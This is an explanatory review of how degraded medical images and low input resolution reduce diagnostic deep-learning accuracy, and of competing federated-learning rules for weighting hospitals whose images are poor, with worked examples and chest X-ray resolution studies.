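# Low image resolution and poor acquisition quality in diagnostic deep learning, and what federated training can make up for

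## How diagnostic networks read images and how hospitals train one together

Diagnostic deep learning uses neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, to find disease in medical images. For instance, a network might take in a digital chest X-ray and return a probability of pneumonia. Its developers train it on thousands of images already labeled with a diagnosis, and it usually does best on new images that resemble those.

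Old equipment, low radiation doses, hurried positioning and slow internet links leave some hospitals with many degraded images, meaning images with less usable detail than the examination normally gives. Diagnostic networks lose accuracy on such images. Federated learning lets these hospitals train a network jointly with better-equipped ones while every patient's images stay where they are, and some researchers think this recovers part of the lost accuracy. Here, a site is any hospital or clinic that takes part in the training or uses the finished model. A poor-quality site has mostly degraded images, and a clean site has images that meet the usual standard for the examination.

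### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, typically from 0 for black to 255 for white. The standard diagnostic network, the convolutional neural network, processes this grid in layers. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains the procedure for radiologists. The network uses a kernel, a small grid of numbers that is usually 3 × 3. It lays the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each kernel number by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Then it moves the kernel along by one pixel and repeats the calculation.

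A 3×3 kernel with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. Over an even patch of grey, its weighted sum is zero. Over a sharp boundary, where the pixels jump from 50 to 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. If blur spreads the same jump evenly over four pixel steps, the largest sum is 225. The edge is still in the image, but its signal is half as strong, and random speckle can hide it more easily.

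After each convolution the network sets negative sums to zero, and some convolutions are followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. A 26 × 26 map then becomes 13 × 13, so each kernel in later layers covers more of the original image. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) surveys visualisations of trained networks, which show early layers responding to edges and bars, later ones to textures and the last ones to whole objects, though one of the visualisation methods does not reliably show edges in the early layers. In a chest X-ray, these features might be the edge of a rib, then the texture of lung tissue, then a patch of consolidation. The final layers combine the features into a probability for each diagnosis.

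The kernels start as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them. The network makes a prediction for a labelled image, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Parameters are the numbers in the network that training can change, and there are often millions of them. The resulting kernels suit the training images, so kernels tuned on sharp films will fit blurred ones less well, even where a human reader could still make the diagnosis.

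### Acquired resolution and input resolution

"Resolution" can mean two things. Acquired resolution is the finest detail that the scanner or camera recorded. Input resolution is the size in pixels to which software scales the image before passing it to the network.

Chest X-rays have a high pixel count. *Evaluation of a quality control phantom for digital chest radiography* gives pixel sizes of 0.17 to 0.2 mm for a 35 × 43 cm cassette, which is about 2,000 × 2,500 pixels at the finer setting. The pixel count limits how much detail an image can show, but an image with many pixels can still be blurred. Sharpness also depends on the focus of the X-ray tube and on the distances between source, patient and detector, as Bastos and Nogueira (2025) point out in *Image quality in diagnostic radiology*.

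Very little of this image data reaches the network. According to *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*, most studies that train networks to outline structures in chest X-rays first shrink the films to 224 × 224 pixels. That leaves about 50,000 pixels out of five million, or about 1%. Each pixel then covers nearly 2 mm along the film's longer side, so a 5 mm nodule is about three pixels across. At 512 × 512, it would be six or seven.

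Images are shrunk mainly to limit the computing resources that training needs. Doubling the side of an image quadruples the number of pixels, and the memory needed for training rises with it. In *MetaChest*, a study of 479,215 chest X-rays, Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda (2026) could not train the common network DenseNet-121 at 768 × 768 because their graphics processors ran out of memory. Researchers also use 224 or 256 pixels out of habit. They took these sizes from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, but the opacities that separate one lung disease from another are far subtler than the differences between cars and dogs. A network also needs its images in one uniform size, which is often a compromise. In *Automated Detection of Positioning Errors in Bitewing Radiographs Using Deep Learning*, Rabelo, Huang and colleagues (2026) scaled dental X-rays from 1980 × 1486 pixels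 down to 512 × 512. Shrinking images somewhat reduces accuracy on fine findings.

Resizing images to a network's input size hides some of the differences between hospitals. *Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists retinal photographs larger than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels in one widely used collection and skin photographs of 600 × 450 in a standard set. If the network takes in 224 × 224 pixels, a retinal camera with half as many pixels along each side still supplies far more than the network uses, so its lower resolution may do no harm. If the acquired resolution is below the input resolution, software can enlarge the image to the required size, but it fills the new pixels by interpolating between the old ones, which recovers no detail.

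### Four ways an image goes wrong

Coarse sampling is one of several kinds of image degradation. *Image Quality Assessment Methods in Clinical Diagnostic Imaging* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and Strzelecki, 2026) centres on the point that whether an image counts as poor depends on the task. Finding tiny calcifications, for example, requires a different balance of sharpness, contrast and noise from measuring blood flow. Four defects are common.

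Noise is random fluctuation in the signal that hides fine detail, and its most common cause in X-ray imaging is a low radiation dose. The fluctuation grows only as the square root of the number of X-ray photons that arrive, so the relative error is about 1% at a pixel that receives 10,000 photons and 10% at one that receives 100. A clinic that lowers the dose to protect children accepts more noise.

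Blur is the smearing of boundaries between structures. Patients often cause it by moving or breathing during the exposure, and large pixels and the detector itself add to it.

Lossy compression shrinks a file by permanently discarding part of the image. Methods such as JPEG drop fine texture first, as *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* describes for microscope slides. They also process the image in small squares, so heavy compression leaves visible blocks. Slow internet links are the typical reason for compressing images this way. Ewing and Holmes (2022), in *Evaluation of Current and Former Teleradiology Systems in Africa*, cite 1 fixed-broadband subscription per 100 inhabitants in Africa, compared with 35 in Europe, and report that some services there compress X-rays to JPEG to get them to a distant radiologist at all.

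Poor technique includes a rotated patient, lungs cut off at the edge of the film, a shallow breath, and too much or too little radiation. Bad positioning is often the most common reason for rejecting an image. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, 2023) reviews one audit of 66,063 X-rays of all body parts in which staff rejected 6,002, 77% of them for positioning. The mix varies by place. In a Nigerian audit from the same review, staff rejected 37% of chest films, and wrong exposure accounted for 60% of rejections. Digital systems can correct much of the wrong exposure afterwards, but software cannot recover the top of a lung that the image left out.

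These defects tend to occur together. *Contextual dimensions of pediatric tuberculosis imaging* describes low-resource settings where staff set exposures manually and quality assurance is weak, so image quality may vary from one film to the next. Poor films are not always the fault of staff. Dasegowda and colleagues stress that technologists often have little room to do better when using a portable machine at the bedside of a critically ill patient, a common situation in large academic hospitals.

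### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A small example shows how researchers evaluate a diagnostic network. Suppose a network scores ten patients for pneumonia, and the hospital treats any score above 0.5 as a positive result. The four patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six healthy patients score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the network catches, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, here five of six, or 83%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, here eight of ten, or 80%. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 0.25, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 67%. Accuracy stays at 80% because the network catches the pneumonia case it missed before but raises two false alarms instead of one.

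Accuracy alone can be very misleading when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a program that calls everybody healthy is 95% accurate. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for European radiologists, therefore advise reading the standard measures alongside others that account for how common the disease is in the patient group.

The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a cut-off. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the sick patient scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

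AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a serious failure at a site with poor-quality images. If degraded images halved every score, the order would not change and the AUC would still be 0.875, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the network would catch none of the four pneumonias. A study that reports only AUC can therefore make a network look safer at such a site than it would be in use.

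### Federated averaging

The simplest way for several hospitals to build one network is pooled training: they copy all their images to one place and train there. Privacy law and patients' wishes often rule that out. Each hospital can instead train a local model on its own images, which leaves a small hospital with very few. Federated learning sits between the two. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed it at Google for data on mobile phones, and their method, federated averaging or FedAvg, is now the usual baseline for hospitals. It runs in rounds:

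1. A central server sends every site a copy of the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own images for a while, often one or a few passes through them.
3. Each site sends the altered parameters back to the server. The images stay at the site.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of images. The result is the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

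In symbols, if site *k* has *n_k* images out of *n* in total and returns the parameters *w_k*, the new shared model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Three sites with 1,000, 800 and 200 images have 2,000 between them. The table follows a single parameter through one round, with invented values.

| Site | Images | Weight | Parameter after local training | Weight × parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
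| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 800 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| C | 200 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Shared model | 2,000 | 1.0 | | 0.50 |

Site C has a tenth of the weight in the average. Its own training moved the parameter to 0.90, but the model it receives back has a value of 0.50. Without site C, the other two sites would have averaged 0.46.

If each site took just one training step per round, using all its images at once, the weighted average would exactly match a step of pooled training, with every image counting equally. In practice, sites take many steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate. McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging still makes sense by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average was useless when the networks started from different random numbers, but when they started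 from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of FedAvg begins from a common model.

Site C's weight of a tenth may also overstate its influence, because the larger sites take more steps. If every site makes one pass through its images in batches of 20, site A takes 50 steps in a round, site B 40 and site C 10. Multiplying each site's steps by its weight gives 25, 16 and 1. If the steps are small and similar in size, site C contributes about 2% of the change to the shared model in each round, rather than 10%.

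When images differ between sites, the local models drift towards different solutions, and their average may not suit any site especially well. Researchers have proposed many remedies, including other ways of weighting sites, but plain FedAvg is still hard to beat. *Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions*, by Lee, Gong and colleagues, compared it with seven newer methods on blood cells and skin lesions, and the best of the seven led by less than half a percentage point on either task. However, the sites in that comparison were simulated and differed in their mix of diagnoses. None had systematically worse images than the others, so the result doesn't show how well FedAvg works when one site has poor-quality images.

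FedAvg also does not fully protect patients' privacy, even though the images stay at each site. Rehman, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) warn in *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology* that an attacker can sometimes infer details of the images from the parameters that sites send. They prefer to describe federated learning as a way for hospitals to keep control of their data rather than as a privacy method.

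In the example, site C's only disadvantage was its small dataset. Suppose its 200 images are also the worst of the three sets, noisy and blurred because they come from an ageing machine. Joining gives site C access to a model trained on 1,800 clean images that it could never have collected itself, though they look different from its own. Sites A and B, in turn, receive parameters that site C tuned on degraded images. What does site C gain from joining, and how does its participation affect the other two?

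## Four answers on what to do with a site whose images are poor

Researchers disagree about what to do with a site like C. Some would average its parameters in the ordinary way, some would give it less influence, and some would give it more. Others would worry less about weighting and start with the images.

### Include the site and average as usual

The case for plain averaging starts with the site's lack of good alternatives. *Federated Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Mohan Raj, Morley and Eslami, 2024) describes the problem for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can end in blindness. A poorly equipped clinic has too few good photographs to train an accurate model. A model borrowed from a well-equipped hospital was not trained on photographs like the clinic's, so it makes many mistakes on them. Sending every patient to a specialist is not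 feasible either. The paper cites about 2.5 ophthalmologists per million people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 56.8 per million in the United States.

Federated training could ease both problems. The model can learn the disease from the clean sites, which have enough good photographs, and learn how it looks through a bad camera from the clinic's own. Mohan Raj and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is why their shared model coped with photographs they had deliberately degraded.

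In *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025) trained a tuberculosis model with centres in eight African countries. They kept the chest X-rays from Uganda, which were noticeably worse than the rest, partly because data were scarce. Their trial on public images suggested that a hospital needs more than about 600 X-rays to train a good model alone, and only the Nigerian centre had that many. They also wanted to test federated training under the conditions it would meet in practice. If the shared model performed well despite the Ugandan X-rays, that would be strong evidence for using the method in hospitals with few resources.

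A network trained only on sharp films may come to depend on fine texture, which blurred films lack. If the training set also includes blurred films, depending on fine texture produces errors on them, and training on those errors shifts the parameters towards features that survive blur, such as the outline of a large opacity. Sites with good images could benefit too, since they also take some poor films.

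Fabila and colleagues accept that neural networks are usually sensitive to image quality, but they dispute that one site's poor images must spoil the shared model. Plain averaging gives the model some protection because a small site has little influence on it, but that also limits how much the site benefits from joining. Site C contributes perhaps 2% of the change in each round, which may be too little to fit the model to its images.

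### Include it but count it for less

Other researchers think even a modest weight can do damage if the site's defect is permanent. Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders*, call such a site an "expert forger". Their model for kidney stone images is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on good images, it rebuilds good images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error signals that something is wrong. If one hospital's endoscope is permanently blurry, its local model learns to rebuild blurred images well. Once the server averages that model into the shared one, the shared model does too, and blur no longer raises an alarm at any hospital.

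The argument is strongest for this task because the model should detect blur. In diagnosis, being able to read blurred images does no direct harm, and patients at the hospital with blurry images need a model that can. A weaker concern remains, that averaging in parameters tuned to blur will make the kernels that pick out fine detail less sensitive.

Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, nevertheless extend the argument to a diagnostic task, telling types of kidney stone apart. Ordinary averaging, they object, rests on an equal trust in all sites that is "often violated". Equipment, imaging protocols and the quality of the labels all differ, and a site might even send corrupted parameters on purpose. The server never sees the images, so it cannot tell a broken camera from sabotage. Their method, also called FedAgain, therefore judges each site by two numbers. *E*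 is the error of the current shared model on the site's own validation images, which the site keeps out of training. *D* is how far the site's training then moves the parameters. The trust in site *k* is

$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server weights each site in proportion to its trust. A site gets the most say if the shared model already works well there and local training changes it little.

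In *Personalized and Adaptive Federated Learning for Canine Cardiomegaly Keypoint Prediction*, Li, Zhang and Wang (2026) use chest X-rays of dogs in three countries and similarly argue that models from low-quality or under-trained sites can make the shared model worse. They correct for this more gently, multiplying each site's image count by a factor ranging from 1 for the site with the highest validation loss to 1.3 for the site with the lowest. Each site also keeps the last layers of the network local and shares the rest, so a site with a reduced weight still has some parameters that fit its own images.

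The principle behind this is fair, since most patients attend clean sites and should not get worse diagnoses because a partner hospital has a faulty camera. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues also expect exposure to different hospitals' images to help a model generalise, and they want that benefit without contamination from poor images. But they test the shared model only on clean images. The test leaves out the faulty site's own patients, whose next images will probably be blurred too, so a method could pass it while working poorly for them.

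### Include it and count it for more

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on those patients in *From Optimization to Generalization*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and degraded images are usually a minority, so improving the results on them barely moves the average. If they make up 5% of all images, cutting the loss on them by 0.20 lowers the average by 0.010, while cutting the loss on the other 95% by only 0.02 lowers it by 0.019. Training therefore favours the small gain for the majority, even if nobody intends to neglect the minority.

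The authors would change the goal. Instead of the average loss, training should minimise the loss on whichever image quality the model handles worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a}\ L_a(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *a* for the level of image quality, and *L_a* for the expected loss on images of quality *a*. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Classification Against Quality Shift*, call this Rawlsian max-min fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

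The server does not know which sites have degraded images. However, a proof shows that if every site has the same mix of diagnoses, helping the site where the model performs worst is equivalent to helping the site with the worst images. The server then needs to know only how well the model performs at each site. Where the mix of diagnoses differs, the method uses a standard correction during training. The proof does not account for sites where the model performs badly because the cases are hard or the labels are wrong, and extra weight there would amplify something other than poor image quality.

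Earlier fairness methods gave more weight to sites with a high training loss. Wu and colleagues think this can backfire because a poor-quality site often has few images, and a network can reach a low training loss on those few while still failing on new ones from the same scanner. Their method, FedISM, uses sharpness instead, which is how much the loss rises when the parameters shift slightly in the most harmful direction. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new images. Each site trains to reduce sharpness, and the server gives more weight to sites where it is still high. The later version, FedISM+, starts with a very small shift and enlarges it during training. It can weight sites by either sharpness or the loss after the shift.

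Earlier methods often improved results on degraded images but worsened them on clean ones, and Wu and colleagues also warn that this could discourage well-equipped hospitals from taking part. If those hospitals left, the site with poor images would lose most of the benefit it joined for.

FedAgain and FedISM+ can lead to opposite treatment of a site based on nearly the same signal. Sites A, B and C from the earlier example have 1,000, 800 and 200 images. Suppose the shared model has a loss of 0.2 at A and B and 0.4 at C, and that training at C moves the parameters twice as far as training at A or B. In this example, FedISM+ weights by the square of the loss, since its default exponent is 2, and the shift is close to zero, as it is at the start of training.

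| Rule | What raises a site's weight | Weight of site C |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | More images | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | More images, and a low loss | 8% |
| FedAgain | A low loss and a small change in parameters | 11% |
| FedISM+ | A high loss | 67% |

FedAgain is meant to hold back poor-quality sites, but it gives C slightly more weight than FedAvg does, because its formula ignores the number of images and C is small. Sites A and B get 44% each. FedAgain gives a poor-quality site less weight than a clean one, but not always less than FedAvg would. FedISM+ also ignores the number of images, so a site with a tenth of the data gets two-thirds of the weight, at least until its loss falls.

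### Put image quality first

All of these rules take the images as they are. Tang, Rajwa and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is enough in *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning*. In a study that was not federated, they adapted a foundation model, a large network that had already learned general features from many prostate MRI scans, to diagnostic tasks using a small number of labelled scans of varying quality. They argue that poor scans cause "irreversible information loss and artifact learning". The network cannot learn to use a detail the scanner never recorded, and it may mistake the scanner's defects for signs of disease. They expect this to lead to missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies in the clinic. If they are right, changing a site's weight in the average will not restore details its scanner never recorded.

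They therefore want developers to measure image quality, using the scores that radiologists already assign to prostate scans, and to compare the mix of good and poor scans in training with the mix expected in use. They also call for quality standards for the training data, set separately for each diagnostic task. Tang and colleagues recommend mixing good and poor scans for three of their four tasks, and prefer good scans alone only for deciding whether a lesion is suspicious enough to investigate. This difference would make it awkward to apply one rule to all the models in a federated network.

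Putting quality first also means repairing equipment, training staff and retaking bad images. Software can try to clean up images afterwards. The positions overlap on this point, because Fabila and colleagues, who kept the Ugandan films, also suggest using generative AI to enhance images and make them more alike across hospitals.

The strictest answer is to refuse images that are too poor to read. Some eye-screening systems check each photograph and ask for another if it is unreadable. Without such a check, a network will return a probability for almost any picture, however bad, and a false all-clear can send a patient home with a disease that is damaging their sight. But refusal can also harm patients. If the camera is the problem, the second photograph may be no better than the first, and in a country with few ophthalmologists the patient may never get another examination.

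### Where the positions part

Nobody here disputes that degraded images usually reduce accuracy, or that a site with poor images does badly if it relies on a model trained only on them. None of the weighting rules excludes a site completely, and even FedAgain gives the least trusted site a weight above zero.

The disagreement is largely about why a poor-quality site does badly. Such a site can lose accuracy in three ways. No training can recover information loss, because the detail is not in the image. Mismatch loss occurs because the test images look unlike the training images, and scarcity loss occurs because the site has too few images to train on. Supporters of plain averaging expect a site that joins federated training to recover most of its scarcity loss and much of its mismatch loss. Wu and colleagues think a good deal of mismatch loss remains after averaging, while Tang and colleagues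 put more stress on information loss. Reyes-Amezcua, Li and their co-authors worry mainly that the clean sites might lose accuracy.

Most of this can be put to the test, and the answers bear on the positions in different ways:

1. How much accuracy does low resolution cost? If the cost is small at the input sizes that networks use, a site with an old, coarse detector may need no special treatment.
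2. How much do noise, blur and compression cost? The weighting methods are designed around defects like these, so the case for them depends on how severe the defects are in real hospitals.
3. Can training recover the lost accuracy? If it mostly cannot, better images are the only real remedy.
4. Does federated training raise accuracy at the poor-quality site? The fair comparison is with the best the site could do otherwise, which includes borrowing a model from a clean site and adapting it.
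5. Do the site's data help or harm the shared model? Harm would support a lower weight, and a benefit from variety would support plain averaging.
6. Should the site count for less or for more? Experiments can measure what each choice costs the patients at each kind of site. They cannot settle how much accuracy one group should give up for the other.
7. What can better images, restoration and quality checks achieve, and how many patients would a strict check turn away?

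## How much accuracy low resolution costs

An adult chest film is about 350 mm wide, so a 6 mm lung nodule (a small round spot that may be an early cancer) spans about four pixels when software shrinks the film to 256 pixels across, and about 18 at 1,024 pixels across.

The network then shrinks the image further. DenseNet-121, the convolutional network in most of the older experiments, halves the width of its feature maps five times before the last layer. After two halvings, a four-pixel nodule is one cell wide and has no outline. That cell can still hold a high value, meaning roughly "small bright spot here", but a blood vessel seen end-on produces much the same value. Three more halvings blend the cell with its neighbours.

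| Input width (pixels) | Film covered by one pixel | 6 mm nodule in the input | 6 mm nodule in the last map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.37 mm | 4.4 pixels | 0.14 cells |
| 512 | 0.68 mm | 8.8 pixels | 0.27 cells |
| 1,024 | 0.34 mm | 17.6 pixels | 0.55 cells |
| 2,048 | 0.17 mm | 35.1 pixels | 1.1 cells |

A larger input solves only part of the problem, because the network averages each of its last maps into a single number. Those maps have 8 × 8 = 64 cells with a 256-pixel input and 1,024 cells with a 1,024-pixel input. The nodule fills more of its cell at the higher resolution, but that cell counts for less in the average.

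Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, tested how much small detail is lost in large pretrained networks used without further training. They added tiny marks and blurred spots to clean chest films, then trained a simple classifier to tell altered films from clean ones using only the network's summary of the whole image. For the smallest changes, its AUC was close to 0.5 in most tests, about the same as guessing. When the classifier read only the part of the last layer that covered the altered spot, the AUC was nearly 1. Real lesions showed a similar pattern, with whole-image AUC up to 0.24 lower on films with small lesions than on films with large ones of the same kind. The classifier that read only the altered spot was given its location, which nobody knows before the diagnosis. Still, the detail had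 reached the last layer and averaging over the whole image hid it, so extra pixels help little if the network's final summary loses the detail they add.

### Chest X-ray experiments up to 2023

In an influential 2020 study, Sabottke and Spieler trained networks on chest X-rays at sizes from 32 × 32 to 600 × 600 pixels. For most findings, the AUC peaked between 256 and 448 pixels per side, which seemed to justify the small inputs already in common use.

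Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, thought sizes above 600 pixels should be tested too. They trained DenseNet-121 at five sizes from 64 to 1,024 pixels on ChestX-ray14, a public American collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. The mean AUC was 0.775 at 64 pixels, 0.827 at 256, 0.826 at 512 and 0.842 at 1,024. Going from 256 to 1,024 pixels raised it by 0.015. This means that, on average, for every 1,000 pairs of one patient with a given finding and one without it, the model ranked 15 more pairs correctly.

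The gains behind that average varied widely between findings. Nodules gained 0.042, pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) 0.039, emphysema 0.037 and fibrosis, or scarring, 0.034. These four findings account for about 70% of the total gain. Consolidation and infiltration gained nothing, and masses, which are larger nodules, were marginally worse. Wollek and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 or less could easily be chance. Chance may also explain why nine of the 14 findings scored lower at 512 pixels than at 256.

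Wollek and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a common method that draws a heatmap of the image areas that contributed most to a prediction. They compared these heatmaps with boxes marking the real abnormalities, and counted a hit when the shared area was at least 10% of the total area covered by the two. The heatmaps hit none of the 18 nodules at 256 pixels and below, five at 512 pixels, and eleven at 1,024 pixels. Yet the 256-pixel network had an AUC of 0.761 for nodules, so it detected them better than chance even though its heatmaps missed them. The researchers conclude that low-resolution images make a network more likely to rely on spurious clues.

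They may be right, but the test is harsh on small inputs. The average nodule box covers about 74 × 74 pixels of the 1,024-pixel film. At an input of 256 pixels, one cell of the last map covers 128 × 128 of those pixels. If the heatmap highlights a block of two by two cells, the nodule fills only 8% of it, so the result counts as a miss even when the block is centred on the nodule. Wollek and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap rule penalises very large boxes. For an enlarged heart, the hit rate fell from 96% at 256 pixels to 54% at 1,024 while the AUC stayed at about 0.91, so a rise or fall in heatmap hits is a poor guide to accuracy.

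*The Effect of Image Resolution on Automated Classification of Chest X-rays*, a 2021 preprint by Haque, Dubey and Hinkle, tested resolutions up to 2,048 pixels. The researchers used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of 377,110 films whose most common size is about 2,500 × 3,056 pixels. They also trained DenseNet-121, and they repeated each experiment on five different splits of the patients. The mean AUC rose from 0.805 at 256 pixels to 0.815 at both 512 and 1,024, then fell to 0.807 at 2,048, although they had expected accuracy to rise with each increase in resolution.

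| Finding | Wollek, 256 | Wollek, 1,024 | Haque, 256 | Haque, 1,024 | Haque, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule (Haque: any lung lesion) | 0.761 | 0.803 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.887 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.915 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.799 |
| Mean of 14 findings | 0.827 | 0.842 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.807 |

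Pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall, was the only finding classified best at 2,048 pixels. Often its only sign is a hairline edge. Enlarged hearts were classified best at 256 pixels. The published version, *Effect of image resolution on automated classification of chest X-rays* (Haque, Dubey and colleagues, 2023), added a second network, EfficientNet-B4, and also concluded that high resolution helps with some findings, while many others are classified better from downsized images.

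### Larger experiments since 2025

*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 816,183 chest films in seven collections, one of them pediatric. The team trained two kinds of network, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B/16, which divides the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how they relate. Both started from sets of weights pretrained on everyday images, the most recent of which was Meta's DINOv3.

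Raising resolution from 224 to 512 pixels usually helped in adults, with a median gain of about 0.01. For ConvNeXt-B with DINOv3 weights, the gain ranged from 0.003 on a German collection to 0.025 on a Vietnamese one. The labels probably explain part of that spread. The German collection's six labels include enlarged heart, congestion and effusion but not nodules or pneumothorax, both of which are labeled in the Vietnamese collection. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues grouped findings across collections, small focal lesions and findings that depend on a boundary gained most, while large structures hardly changed. Children's films showed no clear benefit, though that collection has only 7,728 training images and three labels.

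The gains mostly stopped above 512 pixels. The team compared 512 with 1,024 pixels in 15 combinations of network, starting weights and dataset, and found significant improvements in two, of 0.010 and 0.007. Both used ConvNeXt-B on MIMIC-CXR. Total training time rose by a median factor of 4.8.

Accuracy on pneumothorax can improve a good deal with resolution even when the average over ten or 14 findings stays flat. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025) built a network at GE HealthCare and trained it for pneumothorax at three input sizes. The AUC was 0.881 at 518 pixels, 0.925 at 1,022 and 0.949 at 1,540. The test set was small, with 424 films and 177 cases. The network was also trained on outlines of the trapped air, which marked exactly where the fine detail lay, and most chest X-ray collections have no such outlines. For a hospital that wants a pneumothorax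 detector, this single-disease result is more relevant than the average.

For a site that borrows a model, accuracy at an outside hospital matters more than accuracy on the developer's own films. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on two other American collections, where the networks trained at 512 pixels still scored higher, by 0.008 to 0.015. *Sharpness Matters*, a 2022 conference abstract by Kulkarni and Yi, reports a much larger effect for pneumothorax. They trained DenseNet-121 at six sizes on 10,675 films, tuned the training settings separately for each size, and tested on 726 films from an outside source. On films from the original source, the AUC was 0.90 at 224 pixels and 0.97 at 1,024 pixels. On the outside films, it was 0.68 and 0.84.

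If that holds up, low-resolution images reduce accuracy far more at a new hospital than at the training hospital. A plausible reason is that when the edge of the lung isn't visible, the network learns to rely on something that accompanies pneumothorax at the training hospital, such as a chest drain, which may be a less reliable sign elsewhere. But the abstract is inconsistent, because it reports a drop of less than 0.08 between inside and outside films at 1,024 pixels, while its figures give 0.97 − 0.84 = 0.13. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one training source and one outside test set, though a gain of 0.16 on the outside films is hard to attribute to chance.

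### Why more pixels can make a network worse

Networks often do worse on larger images than on shrunken copies of the same images, even though shrinking only discards information. This is probably because of how people train the networks.

Larger images take more memory, so fewer fit into a batch. Haque and colleagues went from 512 images per batch at 256 pixels to 42 at 2,048. With a smaller batch, each training step uses a less representative sample, and the batch averages that DenseNet uses to rescale its feature maps are less stable. The team adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) to compensate, but batch size and resolution still changed together, so their experiment cannot separate their effects.

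The starting weights matter too. Developers usually begin with a network trained on ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels, so its kernels are tuned to edges and textures of a certain width in pixels. A rib is four times as wide on a 1,024-pixel film as on a 256-pixel one, so the same shape appears at a scale the kernels haven't learned. The results from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues support this explanation quite well. When they took ViT-B/16 from 512 to 1,024 pixels, the version with ImageNet weights lost up to 0.079, and the version with weights from DINOv2, Meta's earlier model, lost up to 0.066. The version with weights from DINOv3, which Meta had adapted to high-resolution images, never lost more than 0.004.

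Overfitting may also explain these losses. A network overfits when it memorises quirks of its training images instead of learning the disease, and a larger image contains more quirks. The ImageNet version of ViT-B/16 lost 0.079 on the pediatric collection with 7,728 training films, 0.008 on ChestX-ray14 with 77,870, and 0.003 on MIMIC-CXR with 153,255. This pattern fits overfitting, but the DINOv2 version lost more on ChestX-ray14 than on the pediatric films, so the amount of data cannot be the only cause. A small site training on its own images might still do better with a smaller input, whatever resolution its detector can record.

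Haque and colleagues prefer a fourth explanation. Each cell in the last map depends mostly on a limited patch of the input, called its effective receptive field. This patch stays about the same size in pixels, so it covers less of the chest in a larger image. Judging whether a heart is enlarged requires comparing its width with the chest's, but at 2,048 pixels no cell's patch covers the whole heart. This would explain why detection got worse for enlarged hearts but better for pneumothorax, which small batches alone would not. However, Wollek and colleagues used the same network and saw no fall for enlarged hearts up to 1,024 pixels, and most of the decline in the preprint also came after 1,024. The problem may only affect very large images.

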